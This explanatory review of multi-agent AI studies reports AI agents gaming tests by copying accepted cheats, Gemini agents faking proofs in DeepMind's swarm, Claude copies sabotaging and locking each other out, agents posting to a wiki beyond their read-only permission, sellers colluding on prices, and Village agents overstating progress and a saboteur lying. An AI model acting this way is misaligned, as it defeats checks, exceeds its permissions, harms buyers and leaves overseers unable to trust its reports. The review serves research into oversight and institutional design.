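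An accepted cheat shows the next agent that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat withdraws that permission but leaves the method in the record. Agents may also doubt the rejection, because they could run the visible tests and see that the cheat passed. Killing a bacterium can likewise leave its genes available to others, since some species take up DNA that dead cells release. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

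Warnings worked better if they arrived early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent for a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record. In a separate experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A note in the record instead of the chat had no clear effect.

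#### Spread through networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

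On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. One cheat can therefore spread widely through these networks, but two problems are too few to show how often it would.

### Imitation and selection

Cheating spread in these networks by imitation, and agents changed only because of what they read. There was no selection, because agents that cheated did not leave more copies, receive more tasks or otherwise increase their share of the population.

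The cheating also faded when agents no longer had the earlier conversation. In this respect it differed from the loss of a gene, which offspring inherit without any written record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that stayed in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated.

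Agents can therefore copy cheating even when it does not benefit the cheater. The cheating in these experiments was also not free-riding, because each agent worked on its own copy of the task and cheating took nothing from its teammates.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat should spread. In their set-up, an agent sees k earlier submissions that passed an unreliable check, then writes its own. Let θ be the chance that it cheats and passes when one of the k is a cheat, and u the chance that it passes when none is. If a small fraction x of passing submissions are cheats, about kx of the agents see one. Cheats then make up about kxθ/u of the next round's passing submissions, so each round multiplies their share by

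R = kθ/u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With five examples and a θ of 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents solve 80 per cent of problems honestly and 1.25 if they solve 40 per cent. Cheating spreads more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. But the formula assumes that no agent cheats without seeing an example, and many of Vaid's agents cheated without one. In such a group, cheating would persist even if R were below 1.

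Hu and colleagues trained small models in a setting that rewarded cheating, then showed the small models' code to 14 other models without this training. On hard problems, cheating sometimes persisted through a chain of agents after the original cheater had gone, and in one model's chains it increased. The code comments justifying the cheat also became more persuasive.

Their results also show how selection can reinforce imitation. Several coordinating agents gave more tasks to a coder whose training had led it to cheat than to the same model without that training, because the cheater's record of passed checks looked better. With more tasks, the cheater produces more cheats for other agents to copy. In a separate test, agents that combined several coders' work almost never delivered a cheat if an honest solution had also passed.

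The models most prone to copying cheats differed between the studies. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of Hu and colleagues' trials and GPT-5.5 in under 1 per cent. In Vaid's experiments, however, a newer Claude model resisted and OpenAI's models copied. The studies used different model versions and different cheats, so an operator cannot assume that one company's models are safe. Testing only a single attempt can also miss cheating, because GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 30 per cent of cases where an honest attempt had failed and it had received the error report.

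Imitation is harder to identify outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that cheats spread through a shared library of accepted proofs in a 100-agent Google DeepMind project, which the next section covers. In another case, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

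### Teams with one bad member

Honest agents do not always copy a misbehaving teammate, and sometimes they work around it. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested teams of four gpt-5.4-mini agents in a cooking game. The agents had separate jobs, acted in real time and could chat while they worked. In three-quarters of the 720 episodes, a hidden prompt made one agent misbehave about 30 per cent of the time, in one of three ways:

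| What the bad member did | Someone blamed the right agent | Someone blamed it and described the problem in the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Promised one thing and did another | 90% | 61% |
| Took over teammates' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Left ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% |

Misplaced ingredients did the most damage and took the longest to notice. Teams recovered measurably from broken promises but did not clearly recover from misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the culprit and the problem together. This is plausible, and the effective warnings in Vaid's experiments also described the problem. But the researchers did not control what the agents wrote, and misplaced ingredients may be harder to describe and to fix.

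The bad member gained nothing, so it was a saboteur rather than a free-rider. Its teammates could not remove it or change how it acted, and they often recovered by doing its work themselves. Of the corrections of broken promises, 48 per cent were messages in which the speaker changed its own plan. Taking over the work keeps a team running, but it would encourage a real free-rider, which saves effort whenever someone else steps in.

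Heo and colleagues also told some teams to identify whoever was causing a problem, instead of only pointing it out. This helped against misplaced ingredients, but it cut output by 37.5 per cent in teams with no bad member. Even if the instruction restored a ruined team from zero to normal output, it would raise average output only if more than 27 per cent of teams had a bad member. An operator who expects fewer would do better to keep the instruction to point out problems and ask for culprits only after output drops.

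## Large groups of agents at work: what has been observed

Vaid, Hu and colleagues set out to test whether cheating would spread between agents. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that it had spread through 100 agents they were running to study how a large group collaborates. Much of the evidence on large groups comes from runs like this, in which someone gives many agents a job, leaves them to work for hours or months, and describes what they did. One run can show that something is possible, but finding out how often it happens, or which part of the set-up caused it, takes repeated runs that change one thing at a time.

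### Cheating among 100 mathematical agents

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the DeepMind run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions and randomly assigned mathematical personas. They had to prove 71 mathematical statements, from easy exercises to unsolved conjectures, in a language that lets software check proofs. They could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a library of every proof the checker had accepted. Their instructions warned that the checker would detect any attempt to bypass it and give no credit.

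In 57 minutes the group honestly solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a way to get credit for false proofs. The system automatically added each accepted proof to the library, where agents looking for good techniques found the method and copied it. Over the next 27 minutes the group got credit for the remaining 34 problems, or one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before.

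Of the agents, 14 per cent cheated (9 per cent readily and 5 per cent after first holding back), 24 per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed the method. A little over a third of those that knew about the method used it, compared with the 94 per cent that copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments. The models and tasks were different, so the gap has no single obvious explanation.

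The rules for credit put honest agents at a disadvantage. According to The Next Web, each problem locked permanently once the checker accepted a proof, so a false proof took the problem away from everyone still working on it, which cheating in Vaid's experiments did not do. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents that gave up on honest proofs after cheats repeatedly beat them to a problem with a fraction of the effort. Another agent took the warning seriously until it saw false proofs pass, then decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff".

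The threat was weak anyway, because an agent would earn nothing for a problem it had failed to solve, just as it would for a rejected false proof. For an agent with no honest proof to submit, the penalty P in the deterrence condition, d · P > s, was therefore close to zero. Once false proofs had started to pass, agents could see that the chance of detection, d, was also close to zero.

This was reward hacking, and it also comes close to free-riding. The agents that cheated used the shared library, added nothing of value to it and earned more credit than the agents that contributed. But the extra credit did not give them more copies or more computing power, so the method spread only by imitation. The agent that discovered the method saved it in its memory for future runs. If an operator had carried the highest scorers' memories into those runs, selection could have spread the method too.

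Clark describes the cheats and objectors as roles that emerged in the group, but they seem more like reactions to one event, and they could not have lasted even half an hour. The group did not need any particular agent, since all 100 could do the same work, but it depended completely on one checker.

#### Objectors without power

One objector audited the library, warned three other agents and announced a boycott. Another privately confirmed that the method worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the false credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the checker. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run, and the agents could not dispute a claim, delete a false proof or penalise a cheat. Agents that boycotted the work gave up further credit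 and left more problems for the cheats, so the objectors bore the whole burden of policing and achieved very little.

Paglieri and colleagues blame the design of the institution the agents worked in. They argue that repairing the checker alone would start a contest in which cheats are faster and more persistent. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources, they recommend graduated penalties, ways to resolve disputes, and a say for agents in the rules. This is plausible, but the run did not test it. Most of the agents noticed nothing in 27 minutes, so they would also have needed more time, which a delay before new proofs entered the library might have provided. The same split between cheats and objectors appeared in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Comparing runs with and without permanent locking, and with and without automatic publication,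 would help show what caused the split.

Restricting communication might be a simpler remedy, but it could make fraud harder to spot, since the objectors saw it through the library. Agents may also find other channels. Clark reports that in mid-June 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, which had permission to read the web but not to write to it, found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. In 18,000 posts, they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The wiki became a shared good that no operator had planned. Comparing agents that only read it with agents that also posted would show whether any were free-riding.

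### Agents with power over one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes runs in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, and some locked the others out of the machine.

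Of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Each model had 120 runs, so this difference is much firmer evidence than a single large run could give.

All three agents were following their instructions, which conflicted with one another, and none was free-riding. If agents can mistake such a conflict for hostility, they will sometimes punish contributors when given the power to punish free-riders. The truces also led some agents to abandon what their users had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers conceded. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust planned to suggest measures that would look neutral but favour Rust.

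### Specialists that nobody assigned

Anthropic also asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents received identical prompts, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the core code. These are the results with Claude Mythos Preview:

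| | 45 agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core code |

The agents with a forum built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Specialisation may not explain the result, because these agents also used four times as many tokens and could search wherever flaws were easiest to find. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core code. When the researchers counted only flaws inside it, they judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. A fairer test would give independent agents the same budget and freedom, but no forum.

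The researchers call the methods largely complementary because only 12 of the 266 flaws turned up in both searches. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws in all, and the larger group had already found more than half of those, so the independent agents added nine.

The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so the arrangement as a whole seems to have lasted, but telling whether each agent kept its speciality would require a record of what it searched for over time. The specialists hardly depended on one another, since an agent that missed a flaw did not stop the others from finding theirs. But they all depended on the arbiter, whose mistakes could have affected any result. An agent would have had no obvious way to benefit from leaving the searching to others.

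#### Avoiding conflict by not sharing

Agents that build one piece of software together depend on one another much more. In another experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Some teams received a general instruction to work together, some received a list of roles to fill, and some had one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* a somewhat better outcome at the coding company Cursor, where a long-running group of agents built a web browser that worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

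The game teams proposed changes to the shared code and then had to merge them. As teams grew from 10 agents to 80, they merged a smaller share of their changes, which fits Becker and Murphy's argument that coordination limits how many specialists are worth having. The drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

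Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they did it by hardly working on the same code at all. The researchers measured this by taking the proportion of each file that other agents had written and averaging it over an agent's files, with more weight on files that were mostly its own. For example, an agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another would score

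(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

A score of 0 means the agent worked only on files nobody else had touched. The median agent scored low with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high level of sharing.

Keeping to separate files is a good way to divide labour if the files work together, but it can hide how much agents depend on each other's work. Suppose one agent writes all the code for combat and 79 others write code that relies on it. The combat agent scores 0 for sharing because the score records who wrote each file and ignores who uses it, yet the game fails without that agent's work.

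#### Specialists in information

Agents with identical weights can also specialise by knowing different things, but the group then has to use what each one knows. Anthropic tested this with groups of four that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents supported the worse option, while facts known to only one agent supported the better one. In 400 runs per model, a majority of the group chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time with other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

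Dividing the information among its members made most groups perform much worse than one well-informed generalist. Each group depended on the members who had the decisive facts, but usually failed to act on what those members knew, much like the teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model differ only in their context and the software around them. When these are also alike, the copies often make the same choice, even among thousands of options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their first code branch exactly the same name. When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could have shared their plans and results with each other.

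This weakens the protection that a team gets from having several members do the same job. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain bug with probability q. Suppose also that with probability ρ all the reviewers behave identically, and otherwise they act independently. The chance that all n of them miss the bug is

ρq + (1 − ρ)qⁿ

If q is 10 per cent and the reviewers are fully independent, three of them let the bug through 0.1 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0.3, they let it through 3.1 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers cannot bring this below 3 per cent. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of a second specialist on each task, which made specialisation safer in the two-task example. Using a different model as the second reviewer might help more than adding several copies of the first.

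Correlation also makes a large run less informative than it appears. The usual formula for the effective number of independent observations is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between agents, a sample of 100 is equivalent to about three independent agents. The 9, 5, 24 and 62 per cent in DeepMind's case are therefore much less precise than they would be for 100 unrelated people, and they are less precise still because the agents read one another's work.

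That case also shows that copies do not always act alike. DeepMind's agents had the same weights but responded to the exploit in opposite ways. They had different personas, and after an hour they had also read and tried different things. Copies probably act most alike at the start of a task, or when something new reaches all of them at once.

#### Flooding a shared queue

Copies of an agent can overload a shared resource when each does what would have worked for one alone. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At that rate, about 22 programs could produce 2.4 million requests in an hour.

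Asking more often helps an agent only while the others ask less. Once they all do it, none has an advantage and the system has to handle the extra requests. So a queue does not solve the overcrowding in Johnson's experiments unless something also limits how often each agent can ask. The researchers suggest a forum where agents could agree on rules, but expect its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. A fixed limit on requests would not need the agents' agreement.

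Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma showed the same lack of variety. Although they could communicate, they settled on one strategy and all stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

Similar agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. In groups of three to eight competing sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one matched each other's prices to the penny using the public listings. The sellers kept cooperating, which would have meant higher prices for buyers. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. One of its examples is a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting a campaign among sub-agents.

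### The AI Village

Most of these runs lasted for hours, but the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has followed a mixed group of models for over a year. It began with four agents working two hours a day and had 27 working eight hours a day when Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents share a group chat and pursue a new goal every one to three weeks, such as running an online shop or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site and stresses that it is not a controlled experiment.

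Some agents have had lasting habits, though these were not necessarily roles. According to the AI Village blog, OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. This had no clear benefit for the other agents. Some agents also sat idle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was struggling with technical faults, kept promising progress and once stopped 80 minutes early. When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others tended to follow. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. This idleness was not free-riding, because the agents gained nothing by stopping.

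The Village's agents add plenty to shared records, but they don't show newcomers the onboarding guides they write, and they later relearn lessons they had already listed. Kozobarich cites TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, in which written records made knowledge more stable only if later agents read and built on them.

When agents do read a shared record, they depend on whichever agent wrote each entry, and one bad entry can mislead all of them. During the poverty project, the charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection of a benefits checker that the agents had built. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using it to check over 100 million people. Each agent condenses its memory as it fills up, which tends to preserve a conclusion and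 lose the doubts that went with it.

When the agents tried to police each other, they voted some out on bad evidence and were talked into doubting a saboteur's confession. In one project, they built a game together while some of them secretly tried to sabotage it, and the group could vote out suspects. It voted out GPT-5 after another agent claimed to see a nonexistent hidden message in the spacing of its code. It also voted out Claude Code after a technical failure, and let the vote stand even after an organiser explained what had happened. Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so confidently enough to make others doubt their own records.

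Newer models have done more work. In the same chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the older Sonnet 3.7 played eight. When the agents made exhibits for a digital museum, Opus made 18 and Sonnet made eight. These are fair comparisons of individual output because both agents had the same goal at the same time, but they are weak evidence of how much either one helped the rest of the group.

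An agent's departure from the Village could in principle show how much the group relied on it, but only if little else changes around the same time. Grok 4 left on 29 October 2025. Five days later, the agents started a new goal, making a daily puzzle game, and GPT-5.1 joined while they were still working on it. Any change in the group's output could have come from losing Grok 4, the new goal or the new member. To separate these effects, the organisers would have to remove one agent partway through a goal, keep everything else the same, and do this several times with different agents.
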